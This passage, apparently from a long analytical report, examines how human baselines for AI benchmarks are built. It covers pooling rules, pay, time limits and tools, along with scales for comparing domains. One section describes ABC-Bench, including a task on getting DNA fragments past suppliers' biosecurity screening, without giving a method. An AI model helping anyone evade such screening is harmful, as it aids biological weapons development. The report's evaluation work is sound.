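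*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) has the largest set of human results for ARC-AGI-1, from 1,729 crowdworkers who tried the 800 public puzzles between them. Most people got five puzzles and three attempts at each, and nobody took the whole test. The paper averages the success rates of the individual puzzles, which gives 76.2 percent on the 400 training puzzles and 64.2 percent on the 400 harder evaluation puzzles. AI systems get only two attempts, and counting only people's first two lowers the evaluation score to 60.2 percent.

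Calculating a mean score requires deciding how to count people who quit. About a quarter of the participants in the evaluation half (242 of 946) left before finishing. The average falls to 55.9 percent if they would have failed every remaining puzzle and rises to 68.9 percent if they would have solved them all. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic, but a 13-point range is wide compared with the gaps people cite when they announce that a model has passed humans.

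About ten people tried each evaluation puzzle. If their errors had been independent, a 64 percent success rate would mean that about 4 of the 400 puzzles were solved by everyone who tried them, and almost certainly none were failed by everyone. In fact, 22 were solved by everyone and 5 by no one. People therefore tended to fail the same puzzles, but pooling their answers still raises the score, because 98.8 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. The human baseline is 64 percent if the scores are averaged and 99 percent if a puzzle counts as solved when anyone solves it.

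The Policy Lab credits its 77 percent figure for crowdworkers to ARC Prize. That figure is close to LeGris and colleagues' upper estimate of 77.2 percent on the training puzzles. Part of the difference between 64 and 77 percent may therefore come from which puzzles people got, since both groups were crowdworkers on the same platform.

The origin of the 98 percent figure is less clear. The Policy Lab lists it twice, once for a panel in which at least two people had to solve a puzzle and once for graduates in science and technical subjects. According to ARC Prize's own paper, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), two people tried the original private puzzles and scored 97 and 98 percent, and between them they solved every one. The 98 percent therefore looks like the better of two individual scores, and the "at least two people" rule seems to have come from the next version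 of the test.

The choice of human score affected how people could describe a well-known AI result. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with a modest computing budget and 88 percent with a much larger one. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first time a system surpassed the "nominal human baseline". The lower-compute run beat the crowdworker mean of 64, fell one point short of the crowdworker mean of 77 and was far behind both of ARC Prize's testers. The higher-compute run beat both means but neither tester. These comparisons are all approximate because the puzzle sets differed.

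### ARC-AGI-2: 60 or 100 percent

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues at ARC Prize recruited 407 members of the public, who made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 candidate test grids. About 62 percent of the attempts succeeded. A candidate puzzle remained eligible only if at least two people solved it within their first two attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the average human score is 60 percent and that each evaluation task was solved by at least two people.

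Leading AI scores in 2026 fall between these two numbers. ARC Prize has verified a score of 92.5 percent, and OpenAI lists 95.0 percent in its own results. Both scores are more than 30 points above the average test-taker's 60 percent, but 7.5 and 5 points below the 100 percent that humans get under the "at least two people" rule. The same AI scores can therefore support a claim that AI still trails ordinary people on abstract puzzles or that it passed them long ago, depending on the human score used for comparison.

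The 100 percent is a group score. Participants tried about 33 test grids each, on average, and different people supplied the two successes for different puzzles. The score couldn't have been lower, because ARC Prize dropped the puzzles that fewer than two people solved, much as GPQA left out the questions that its specialists got wrong. When the test launched, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that two attempts per task "matches the rules we hold for AI". The number of attempts does match, but an AI system has to solve every puzzle itself, while the human group gets credit for a puzzle if any two of its members solve it.

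The filter shows that a puzzle is possible for people without special training, but it can also admit puzzles that most people can't solve. If ten people try a puzzle that only a quarter of the public can solve, there is a 76 percent chance that at least two of them solve it. For a puzzle that only one person in ten can solve, the chance is still 26 percent. About a third of the candidate puzzles had several test grids, and solving one grid was enough to count at this stage, although ARC Prize later had two testers complete every puzzle in the evaluation sets.

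The average also depends on which attempts are counted and how they are combined. The 62 percent figure includes attempts at puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped. Chollet and colleagues also report that people completed 66 percent of the test grids they attempted, and 75 percent when the results are aggregated by task, though the 75 probably includes many of the easier training puzzles. The researchers counted any puzzle viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so people who skipped a puzzle after a brief look lowered the average. A model that scores 92.5 percent would beat the average person under any of these choices, but a model at 65 would be above or below average depending on which figure its developer quoted.

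For most purposes, the mean human score is the fairer comparison with a single AI system. The 100 percent figure is useful for checking whether models still fail puzzles that some untrained people can solve, and at 92.5 percent they do. To compare a group with a group, one could also pool AI systems and give credit for each puzzle that at least two of ten solved. The pooled score would probably be higher than any one system's, though the gain might be small if the systems share training data and therefore make the same mistakes.

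### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The human baseline counts how many actions people needed, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explain how it becomes a score:

1. Ten members of the public play a game for the first time. ARC Prize considers the game for inclusion only if at least two of them finish every level.
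2. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how few actions they used. The human baseline is the action count of the upper-median finisher, meaning third place if four or five people finished and sixth place if all ten did.
3. When an AI system finishes the level, ARC Prize divides the human count by the system's count and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25 percent and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent.
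4. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Without it, a system that found a two-action trick for a 20-action level could distort the score for the whole game.
5. The score for a game is an average of its level scores, weighted so that level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system finished. The total score is the average over all games.

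In an invented game with five levels, whose weights add up to 15, an AI system finishes only the first two levels. It matches the baseline of 10 actions on level 1 and needs 40 actions on level 2, where the baseline is 20. Its level scores are 100 and 25 percent, and its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 15, or 10 percent.

*ARC-AGI-3* is unclear about the maximum score for a level. Its formula applies the cap of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132 percent, but the surrounding text gives the maximum as 115 percent. ARC Prize stops a system once it has taken five times as many actions as the human count, so a finished level can't score below 4 percent. The system that takes 100 actions instead of 10 would get nothing.

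ARC Prize summarises human performance by saying that people can solve 100 percent of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this follows from the rule for including games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how often people finished each of the 25 public games. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across all 25, people finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42 percent. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for the official scores, are harder for both people and AI, so the human completion rate there may be lower.

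The baseline includes only people who finished the level, not those who got stuck. In one public game, 3 of 14 players reached the end, so the baseline for its last level is the second-best result among three people. Even among the finishers, a little under half used more actions than the baseline and would score below 100 percent on that level. A typical member of the public would therefore score well below 100 on the whole test, and an AI system that scored 100 would have done something few participants could do across all the games.

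momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1 percent "basically p-hacking", because the scoring guarantees a high human score and punishes anything below it. The complaint is fair as far as the 100 percent goes. momom2 also describes the test as nearly all-or-nothing, a matter of matching the best human or failing, and that goes too far. The baseline is a middling finisher, and a system that needs 40 percent more actions than that person still gets about half the credit. It would also be hard to find any reasonable pooling rule under which the AI systems of March 2026 came close to people. Models released since then score far higher, so the choice of rule now matters more than it did at launch.

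### Did a new human baseline raise the AI scores?

The first version of the ARC-AGI-3 paper, from March 2026, gave 0.37 percent as the best AI score at launch, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April version gives 0.50 percent, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with Gemini at 0.40. Between the two versions, on April 14, ARC Prize changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on a level's score from 100 to 115 percent of the baseline, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

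ARC Prize gave reasons for both changes. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the shortest solution impossible, so a baseline set by the second-best player partly reflected luck. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on all levels except one still scored below 100 percent.

The new human baseline probably explains most of the rise. On a level that all ten people finish, the baseline moves from second place to sixth, so the human action count goes up and every AI system that finished the level gets a higher score for the same moves. If the second-best players in the invented game above had needed 5 and 14 actions, the system would have scored 3.3 percent under the old baseline and 10 percent under the new one. On a level that only two or three people finish, the second-best player is also the upper median, so nothing changes. The new rule therefore mostly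 affects the early levels, which were presumably the only ones the launch models finished.

The higher cap could hardly have helped them. A system that finishes only the first level of a game can't score more than that level's share of the game, however few actions it uses, and the same was true under the old cap. A system that finishes two levels can offset a slow second level with a very efficient first one, but the first level has so little weight that the gain is tiny.

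Separating the two effects exactly would require scores with only one of the changes applied. The April scores appear to be rounded to the nearest tenth, so Gemini's move from 0.37 to 0.40 may be mostly due to rounding. The changelog lists new versions of 15 games on the same day, but these are all public games, which don't count towards the official scores. ARC Prize estimated that its two changes together made a difference of about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That estimate can't describe the launch leaderboard, where the best score rose by 0.13 points, and it may refer to the public games.

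### Best attempts and joint totals

Studies of harder tasks often have too few experts for a useful average, so researchers use the best result instead. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose and interpret experiments in machine-learning research. Each of its eight tasks set an open-ended goal, such as training a better small language model. The person or model being tested proposed experiments, and a separate AI coding agent ran them. Each run ended after 40 hours of use on a single graphics processor or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the expert baseline.

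They report results as a compute multiplier. If the best expert needed all 40 GPU hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5, the best model, got 2.30, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its lead looks smaller when measured by the quality of the final result. It improved on a deliberately weak starting solution by 1.14 times as much as the best expert did.

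Each human score is the best of about three attempts, while a model's score is the average of six runs per task. The eight best attempts may belong to eight different people, so the "expert" in the comparison could be better than any one participant. This makes the result for Opus 5.5 more impressive, because the model's typical run beat the best available expert. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 also came out ahead, with multipliers of 1.72, 1.60 and 1.29, but their intervals all include 1, so they may not really be better than the best expert. They would probably have a clearer lead over the average expert, since Jaffe and Sherburn saw large differences between the human results.

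The best attempt tends to be better when more people try. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three about 0.85 and the best of ten about 1.5. A task with two experts therefore sets a lower bar than a task with four, even if all six people are equally good. Jaffe and Sherburn's interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because their calculation varies the tasks and the models' runs but treats the experts' results as fixed. With one more strong expert on a few tasks, the multiplier could have been noticeably lower. The figure for Opus 5.5 is also indirect, since they compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and then converted the result into human terms.

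A joint total can be higher than even the best single attempt. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has a human score of 35 percent from a contest in which 40 people, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. The Policy Lab's table lists this as the score of a "Committee of Domain Experts", but it is the share of problems solved by at least one team.

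No team can have solved more than 35 percent of the problems, and most probably solved far fewer. If there had been five teams, for example, they could have reached a combined 35 percent if each solved about 8 percent independently of the others, or if they all solved the same 35 percent. The *Soohak* comparison with five teams used a similar total. A model that solved 30 percent of the contest problems would have lost to the combined teams but might still have beaten each team individually.

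## Time, tools, pay and practice: the conditions under which people are tested

Two equally able groups, scored by the same pooling rule, can still produce very different human baselines if one has 24 seconds per question and the other has an hour. Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, the ability someone has, and performance, what they show on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who passes an exam by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety.

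A human baseline measures how people perform under particular conditions, which may differ from their competence. In their study of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, LeGris and colleagues write that their averages show how a Mechanical Turk worker typically does at the pay rate on offer, and might have been different if they had paid only for correct answers or put people under more time pressure. Competence is a question of whether any person can solve a puzzle at all, and they think the answer to that may hold up better over time than the averages.

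Test conditions can also hide a machine's ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes language models that can't answer a psychological test in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right answer. It also notes that people often get instructions and practice trials before a test, while models get only the questions. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, researchers who study language models usually ask whether a good score overstates a model's ability and seldom ask whether a bad score understates it. Researchers should also ask whether low human scores understate people's ability.

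### The language tests behind early "superhuman" claims

In a 2023 audit, Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues found several conditions that probably lowered human scores on the language tests of the time. Workers on SQuAD1.1, the first version of a reading test, earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. That is 24 seconds and about 6 cents to read a question, find the answer in a paragraph and mark it. SQuAD2.0 allowed a minute per question and paid $10.50 an hour. The best systems outscored people by 8.3 points on the first version and by 4.1 on the second. The extra time may have helped people, but the two versions also differed in their questions and in how they scored people, so the audit can't show how much the time mattered.

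People were tested under different conditions on different SuperGLUE tasks. The table shows six of the ten tasks, with the highest score among the five leading systems at the time.

| Task | Pay per hour | Questions people answered | Human score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | $23.75 | 100 (about 3% of the test set) | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| ReCoRD: commonsense reading | $3.60 | — | 91.7 | 96.4 |
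| MultiRC: questions that need several sentences | Unknown | All 166 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | $17 | 500 (17%) | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | — | 300 (21%) | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| COPA: picking the more plausible cause or effect | $23.75 | 100 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The human score was a majority vote on most tasks but a mean on WiC. The systems answered every BoolQ question, while people answered only 100. A score of 89 percent on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the best system's 3.4-point lead could be due entirely to which questions people were given.

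Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that pay of $3.60 an hour could be one reason people did so much worse than systems on ReCoRD, and that the unknown pay on MultiRC might explain why people got 18 percent of its true-or-false answers wrong. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by varying the pay on a single task. BoolQ workers earned more than six times as much as ReCoRD workers and still scored below the best systems, though on a different task.

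Workers lost some points because of errors in the answer key. According to the key for one BoolQ question, it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, but the accompanying passage calls shower gel an acceptable substitute for shampoo, so someone who reads the passage carefully is marked wrong. A system trained on the same dataset can learn patterns in the labels that are unrelated to the passage, and sometimes gets credit for them.

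Practice was probably the biggest difference. Workers saw 30 practice examples for each of the six tasks that SuperGLUE's makers tested themselves, including BoolQ and COPA, while the leading systems had been trained specifically for the tasks. ChatGPT, which hadn't, scored 58.0 on COPA at the time, compared with 100 for people and 99.4 for the best specialised system. Tedeschi and colleagues recommend training people properly and paying them more, to match some of the effort that developers put into improving their systems.

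### A time limit can decide who wins

In 2024 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, released RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a training script run faster without changing its behaviour. Each task should take a human expert about eight hours. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025), with a two-hour budget the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours people outscored the systems two to one.

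The tasks measure things like the logarithm of a program's running time, so a ratio such as "four times" depends on where the scale puts zero. The 32-hour human score is also unlikely to come from individuals working for 32 hours, because another METR study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reports that the human experts had a fixed limit of eight hours. The score presumably combines several eight-hour attempts, for example by taking the best of four, so it would depend on the pooling rule as well as on time. The experts could also use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues say may have raised their scores.

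People's slow start probably explains much of the switch. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI can replicate AI research papers, found the same pattern when it gave people and OpenAI's o1 similar instructions. The model earned most of its score in the first hour of a 36-hour run and then levelled off. Human scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because participants were still trying to understand the paper, but passed o1's after 24 hours. That time includes periods when experiments ran unattended, so participants worked for less than 24 hours.

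Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A model reads the same instructions in seconds, so a tight time limit rewards it for reading speed, which may matter very little to someone who doesn't need the work for several days.

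The models in these comparisons are now old. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put that model level with a human expert at the 28th percentile on RE-Bench when the model had 16 hours per task, well behind o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on a revised set of tasks, but said those tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. People's lead on RE-Bench with long time budgets has probably shrunk or disappeared since 2024, but measuring the change would require a rerun under the original conditions.

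### Paid to give up early

Pay can affect how people behave as well as how hard they try. For most of the tasks in the time-horizon study, METR paid skilled professionals a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than others. Kwa and colleagues concluded that this encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up, then move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for people in the same way as for the models, it came out at about 90 minutes. They had expected about eight hours, because they paid people for up to eight hours per task. They call the human figure artificially low and warn against comparing it directly with the models' figures. A direct comparison would imply that o3, at 110 minutes, had already overtaken human professionals. Their main measure leaves out failed human attempts, which excludes people who got bored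 but also people who found the task too hard.

Familiarity with the work also affects results. METR gave outside contractors five real problems from its own code and compared them with the staff who maintain that code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one problem, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions were fully acceptable. On a harder one, the maintainer finished in 20 minutes, while the contractor spent 113 and earned a quarter of the marks. The contractors were competent but didn't know the code, like an AI agent on its first attempt. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. Five problems are too few to give a precise ratio, but they show that "what a professional can do in an hour" is a vague measure unless we know how familiar the professional is with the code.

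### Biologists who had to write code

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested specialists under better conditions than most studies offer. The benchmark covers laboratory skills that could help both medicine and a biological attack. Its three tasks are designing DNA fragments that fit together into a longer sequence, getting such fragments past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a robot that handles liquids.

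The human experts had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They got up to five hours and $200 per task. They weren't allowed to use AI, and the researchers checked screenshots of their work to enforce this. Each model tried each task ten times at its highest reasoning setting.

| Task | People tested | Human mean | Range of model means |
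|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 12 | 33% | 70–100% |
| Getting past screening | 13 | 22% | 39–78% |
| Robot code | 9 | 20% | 51–100% |

Liu and colleagues report that all the models they tested outperformed the median expert. The model scores leave out refused attempts, and three leading models refused every attempt at the screening task.

That median was probably a very low bar for fragment design. A model that scored 75 percent beat 7 of the 12 people, one that scored 76 percent beat 11, and a perfect score also beat only 11. Four people must therefore have scored about 75 percent and one got everything right. For the mean to be 33 percent, the other seven must have scored roughly zero. So the median expert scored about zero, and any model that earned some credit would have done better.

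The seven biologists were qualified and the laboratory technique is widely used, so many of them probably failed because of the test's format rather than because they didn't know how to design the fragments. The biologists had to do the task in code, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert would more naturally use a dedicated web tool or work by hand. Liu and colleagues found coding errors in several submissions and suspect that early feedback would have helped people use their time better. The experts spent 175 hours in total, close to five hours per attempt, so some of them may have run out of time.

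The objection about format is weaker for the robot task, since both people and models had to write code to control the robot. Several models outscored all the experts on this task, two of them with perfect scores. In a separate laboratory check, scripts written by OpenAI's older o4-mini assembled DNA correctly on a real robot in all three experiments, after a person had passed error messages back to the model. The models' skill on this task looks real, even if the experts' 20 percent understates what biologists could do with more time or better feedback.

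### Physicians without search engines

The medical result in the uneven-frontier chart, where physicians averaged 20 percent and an AI system at least 80, comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study. Each physician or AI system read two or three sentences about a patient, asked questions, ordered tests and then committed to a diagnosis. A separate language model with the full case file answered the questions and supplied the test results.

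The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had no limit on session time or tests, but they were asked to complete as many cases as possible and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The best of them got 41 percent right, which was below the score of GPT-4o, a much weaker model than today's.

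Nori and colleagues had good reasons to bar the physicians from using search engines, language models and online medical references. The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and are available online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and some search engines now add AI-written summaries. The researchers also wanted to measure what the physicians could do themselves. They concede that physicians in practice can search, consult colleagues and textbooks, and refer a difficult patient to a specialist.

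A rule against looking things up probably hinders a physician more than it hinders a language model, which was trained on a great deal of medical writing. Each physician also worked alone, while the AI system used one model to play five doctors, including one who challenged the others' conclusions and one who monitored the cost of tests. Its most accurate version ran several of these panels and combined their answers. Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with one doctor or a hospital team.

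The study doesn't show how much the ban lowered the physicians' score. A test using unpublished cases would let physicians search without finding the answer, and it could also include specialists. The AI's 60-point lead is so large that it might well survive such a test, at least against generalists. But the popular claim that AI is four times better than doctors at diagnosis is based on doctors working without most of what they normally rely on.

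### Should people and AI work under the same rules?

Giving people and models the same rules makes it easier to identify why their scores differ. If physicians could ask a chatbot during a test, their score would partly measure the chatbot. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) gave people and models one attempt at each ARC puzzle, although other ARC evaluations allow two or three. If the number of attempts had differed, that alone could have caused a gap between their scores.

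But applying the same rule to people and machines can favour one side. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone's argument that differences in how people and machines take a test can obscure what they are able to do. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for the constraints of both. Having to write Python, for example, constrains a biologist more than a language model. The study of ARC puzzles acknowledges that other prompts might have got better results from the models, and it didn't try their higher-effort reasoning settings.

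The alternative approach lets each side work as it normally would. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that people may need extra time, proper tools and good pay to score well, just as a model needs effort from its developer. It also advises that tests of dangerous abilities should often match the conditions a potential attacker would face. An attacker who needs DNA fragments can use any web tool that helps, so a baseline from people who had to write code is weak evidence of how much a model would help. Liu and colleagues also favour letting people use their usual tools, even when these differ from the agents'.

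People's usual tools now include AI, which makes human baselines harder to interpret. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a November test of how well models build AI applications, gave two people per task a soft limit of four hours and let them use Claude Code, a programming assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the benchmark's own agent used. The agent's average score was below the better human attempt on most tasks, and at or below both attempts on three of them, but neither side was consistently ahead. Because the test had only two people per task and used the better one for comparison, it is weak evidence about professionals in general. The results do suggest that a person still adds something to the model, but they don't show what the person could do without AI, and a baseline like this will rise whenever the assistant improves.

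Normal working conditions are the better guide when deciding whether to hand work over to an AI system, because the alternative is a person with a browser, colleagues and perhaps another AI system. Giving people and AI identical rules is more useful for finding out why one side did better. A study that has the resources could test people both with and without their tools to show how much of a low score comes from the rules. An easier improvement is to report how long people actually spent on a typical question as well as how long they were allowed, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests. In the Microsoft study, the physicians had no time limit but spent less than 12 minutes on cases that a medical journal had chosen partly because they were hard.

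## Ways to put different domains on one human scale

Even a carefully collected human baseline applies to only one test. Comparing an AI system's ability in science with its ability to use a desktop computer therefore involves two baselines, usually from different people. This comparison requires a common scale that measures AI and human results from different domains against the same human reference.

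Researchers have tried dividing an AI score by the human score on the same test, ranking a system within one sample of adults, estimating what share of the world's population could do a task, and measuring how long people need to do it. Score ratios and time measurements have produced long series of AI results, while the other two methods are still mostly at the design stage.

### Dividing by each test's human score

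The simplest conversion appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), in a chart that follows eleven benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. For each benchmark and year, the calculation is:

relative performance = (best AI score that year ÷ human baseline) × 100%

One method expresses the best model's score as a percentage of the human score, so the human baselines all fall on one horizontal line at 100. If the best model scores 84 and people score 80, the model stands at 105 percent. The method needs only one human score per benchmark, so it takes little work and works for old tests as well as new ones.

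On the chart, AI systems have met or passed the line on older tests such as ImageNet (recognising what a photo shows), SuperGLUE and MMLU. More recently, they reached it or came close on GPQA Diamond, MMMU (college-level questions with diagrams or tables) and the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They were still below the line on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix, but were approaching it quickly.

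Neither the chart nor its footnote lists the human scores. Elsewhere in the chapter, Stanford HAI identifies the human comparison groups for GPQA Diamond, MMMU and OSWorld. The chart presumably uses the estimated expert score for MMLU and something close to the Olympiad medallist's score for MATH, because its vertical axis ends at 120 percent. OpenAI's o1 models scored above 90 percent on both tests in 2024, which is well over 200 percent of what MMLU's crowdworkers got (34.5 percent) or what a PhD student got on a sample of MATH (40 percent).

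| Benchmark | People behind the 100% line | AI score relative to theirs | Same AI score relative to another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Specialists who checked the questions (81.2%) | 115% | 425% (PhD-level people from other fields) |
| MMLU | Strong exam candidates, partly estimated (89.8%) | 103% | 268% (crowdworkers) |
| MATH | Probably one Olympiad gold medallist (90%) | 105% | 237% (one computer science PhD student) |
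| MMMU | The best human expert (88.6%) | Just under 100% | — |
| OSWorld | Computer science students (about 72%) | 92% | — |

The AI scores for GPQA Diamond, MMMU and OSWorld are the best that Stanford HAI reports, and those for MMLU and MATH are OpenAI's from 2024. The published human scores for SuperGLUE and SQuAD2.0 come mostly from crowdworkers. For ImageNet, the AIME, SWE-bench Verified and VQA (questions about pictures), neither the chart nor the text beside it identifies the human comparison group.

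Dividing by the human score sets every comparison group to 100, even though the groups are very different. One is the best expert on a test, another is specialists answering questions that were kept partly because they got them right, and another is students using unfamiliar software. The choice of group affects how AI's abilities compare across domains. The scores of 115 on GPQA Diamond and 92 on OSWorld, a gap of 23 points, might suggest that AI is somewhat better at science than at using a computer. If scientists from other fields had set the GPQA baseline, the gap would be 333 points. If experienced office workers had set the OSWorld baseline, the OSWorld score would probably be lower.

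The line for SWE-bench Verified is harder to reconstruct. Stanford HAI writes that performance rose from about 60 percent to close to 100 percent in a year, but the best score in its section on the test is 76.8 percent. If the larger figure is a percentage of the human baseline, that baseline must be near 80 percent, but the section doesn't mention any people who took the test.

Dividing by the human score also distorts results near the top and bottom of a test. A perfect score on MATH would be only 111 percent of the medallist's 90, while a perfect score on OSWorld would be 139 percent of the students' 72. A line can therefore flatten because scores are close to the test's maximum, even if the models are still improving. Blind guessing on GPQA Diamond gets 25 percent of the questions right, which is 31 percent of the specialists' score, so a model that knows no science would seem to be almost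 a third of the way to expert level.

Small differences above the line can also matter more than they seem to. At 105 percent on MATH, o1 made about half as many mistakes as the medallist, getting about 5 percent of the problems wrong compared with the medallist's 10 percent.

The ratio also depends on which score goes into it. On Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos that isn't on the chart, the best model answered 66 percent of the questions correctly, which is 89 percent of the human baseline of 74.4. The benchmark also measures how much a test-taker improves after watching a video. Human experts gained 33.1 percentage points and the best model 15.6, which is 47 percent of the human gain. The second ratio is presumably the better measure of how well models learn.

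Clock reading isn't on the chart either. The best model in March 2026 would appear at 56 percent of the human score, but that ratio doesn't reflect the size of the mistakes. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

### Ranking within one sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues would avoid mixing different groups of people by using one sample for everything, the representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They divide mental ability into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

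People and AI systems would take the same tasks for each faculty. After combining the results into one score per faculty for each person and each system, the researchers would calculate:

percentile = (people who score below the system ÷ people in the sample) × 100

The tasks would have to isolate a particular ability, stay private so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training, and vary in difficulty and format. An independent party would check the tasks and the results. This would be expensive, because every new task would need its own baseline from a large human sample.

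Percentiles take account of how much people differ from one another, which a ratio doesn't. If five adults score 95, 97, 98, 98 and 99 on a test of simple sums and an AI system scores 94, the system reaches about 97 percent of the human mean but is at percentile zero, because everyone beat it. In the invented wiring test, where five members of the public scored between 50 and 80 and the system got 70, it is at 113 percent of the mean and the 80th percentile. A chart of ratios would show the system close to the human average on both tests, while a chart of percentiles would show it last on one and near the top on the other.

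Both charts are accurate, but they would lead to different decisions. A shop that needs correct sums would want to know that the system makes more mistakes than any of the five adults. When a few extra mistakes don't matter, the ratio better shows how small the system's shortfall is.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system whose profile falls below the median on one or more faculties is likely to struggle with at least some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each faculty and would probably do well in many settings. They add that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

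Being above the median on everything is a much harder standard than "as good as the average person", because few people meet it. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, so the real share would be higher. With bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten.

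Estimating the 99th percentile requires a large sample. A random sample of 100 adults has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from the top 1 percent of the population, so a system could outperform all 100 and still be worse than many people. Burnell and colleagues accept that any practical sample will miss part of the human range, and call for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from a profile like this. They also considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to calculate.

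A percentile also stops rising once the system beats everyone. A z-score can keep rising because it measures how many standard deviations a score is from the group's mean. If people average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, an AI score of 100 has a z-score of 4. A harder test could produce a z-score of 8, but nobody in the sample would score close enough to the AI to help interpret the difference between 4 and 8.

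In their March 2026 paper, Burnell and colleagues draw three profiles of hypothetical systems, using hypothetical human scores, but don't measure any real ones. They consider existing benchmarks inadequate for doing so because of large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and because many of the good tests are public. They say they are working with academics to build private tests.

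They also leave partly open how to handle tools. They want to test whole AI systems, including built-in tools, but psychologists usually restrict the tools that people can use in a test. They admit that measuring the whole system is a bit like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They would measure response speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, so a system at the 90th percentile would still have a very good profile if it took six hours to book a flight.

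### Estimating how many people in the world would succeed

Romero and colleagues use the whole world's population as their reference. A task's level depends on how rare success would be:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's people who would solve the task under exam conditions. The base, B, sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, a task that 10 percent of people would solve is at level 1, and one that 1 percent would solve is at level 2. An AI system that could reliably solve level-2 tasks would be doing something one person in a hundred can do, whether the tasks were about chemistry or reading comprehension.

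No test has gone to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate p with the help of language models:

1. They collect questions with known human success rates, leaving out any that need a picture.
2. A language model rates how much each question demands on 18 dimensions of ability and knowledge, from level 0 to level 5 or above. It follows ADeLe, a published set of scoring guides.
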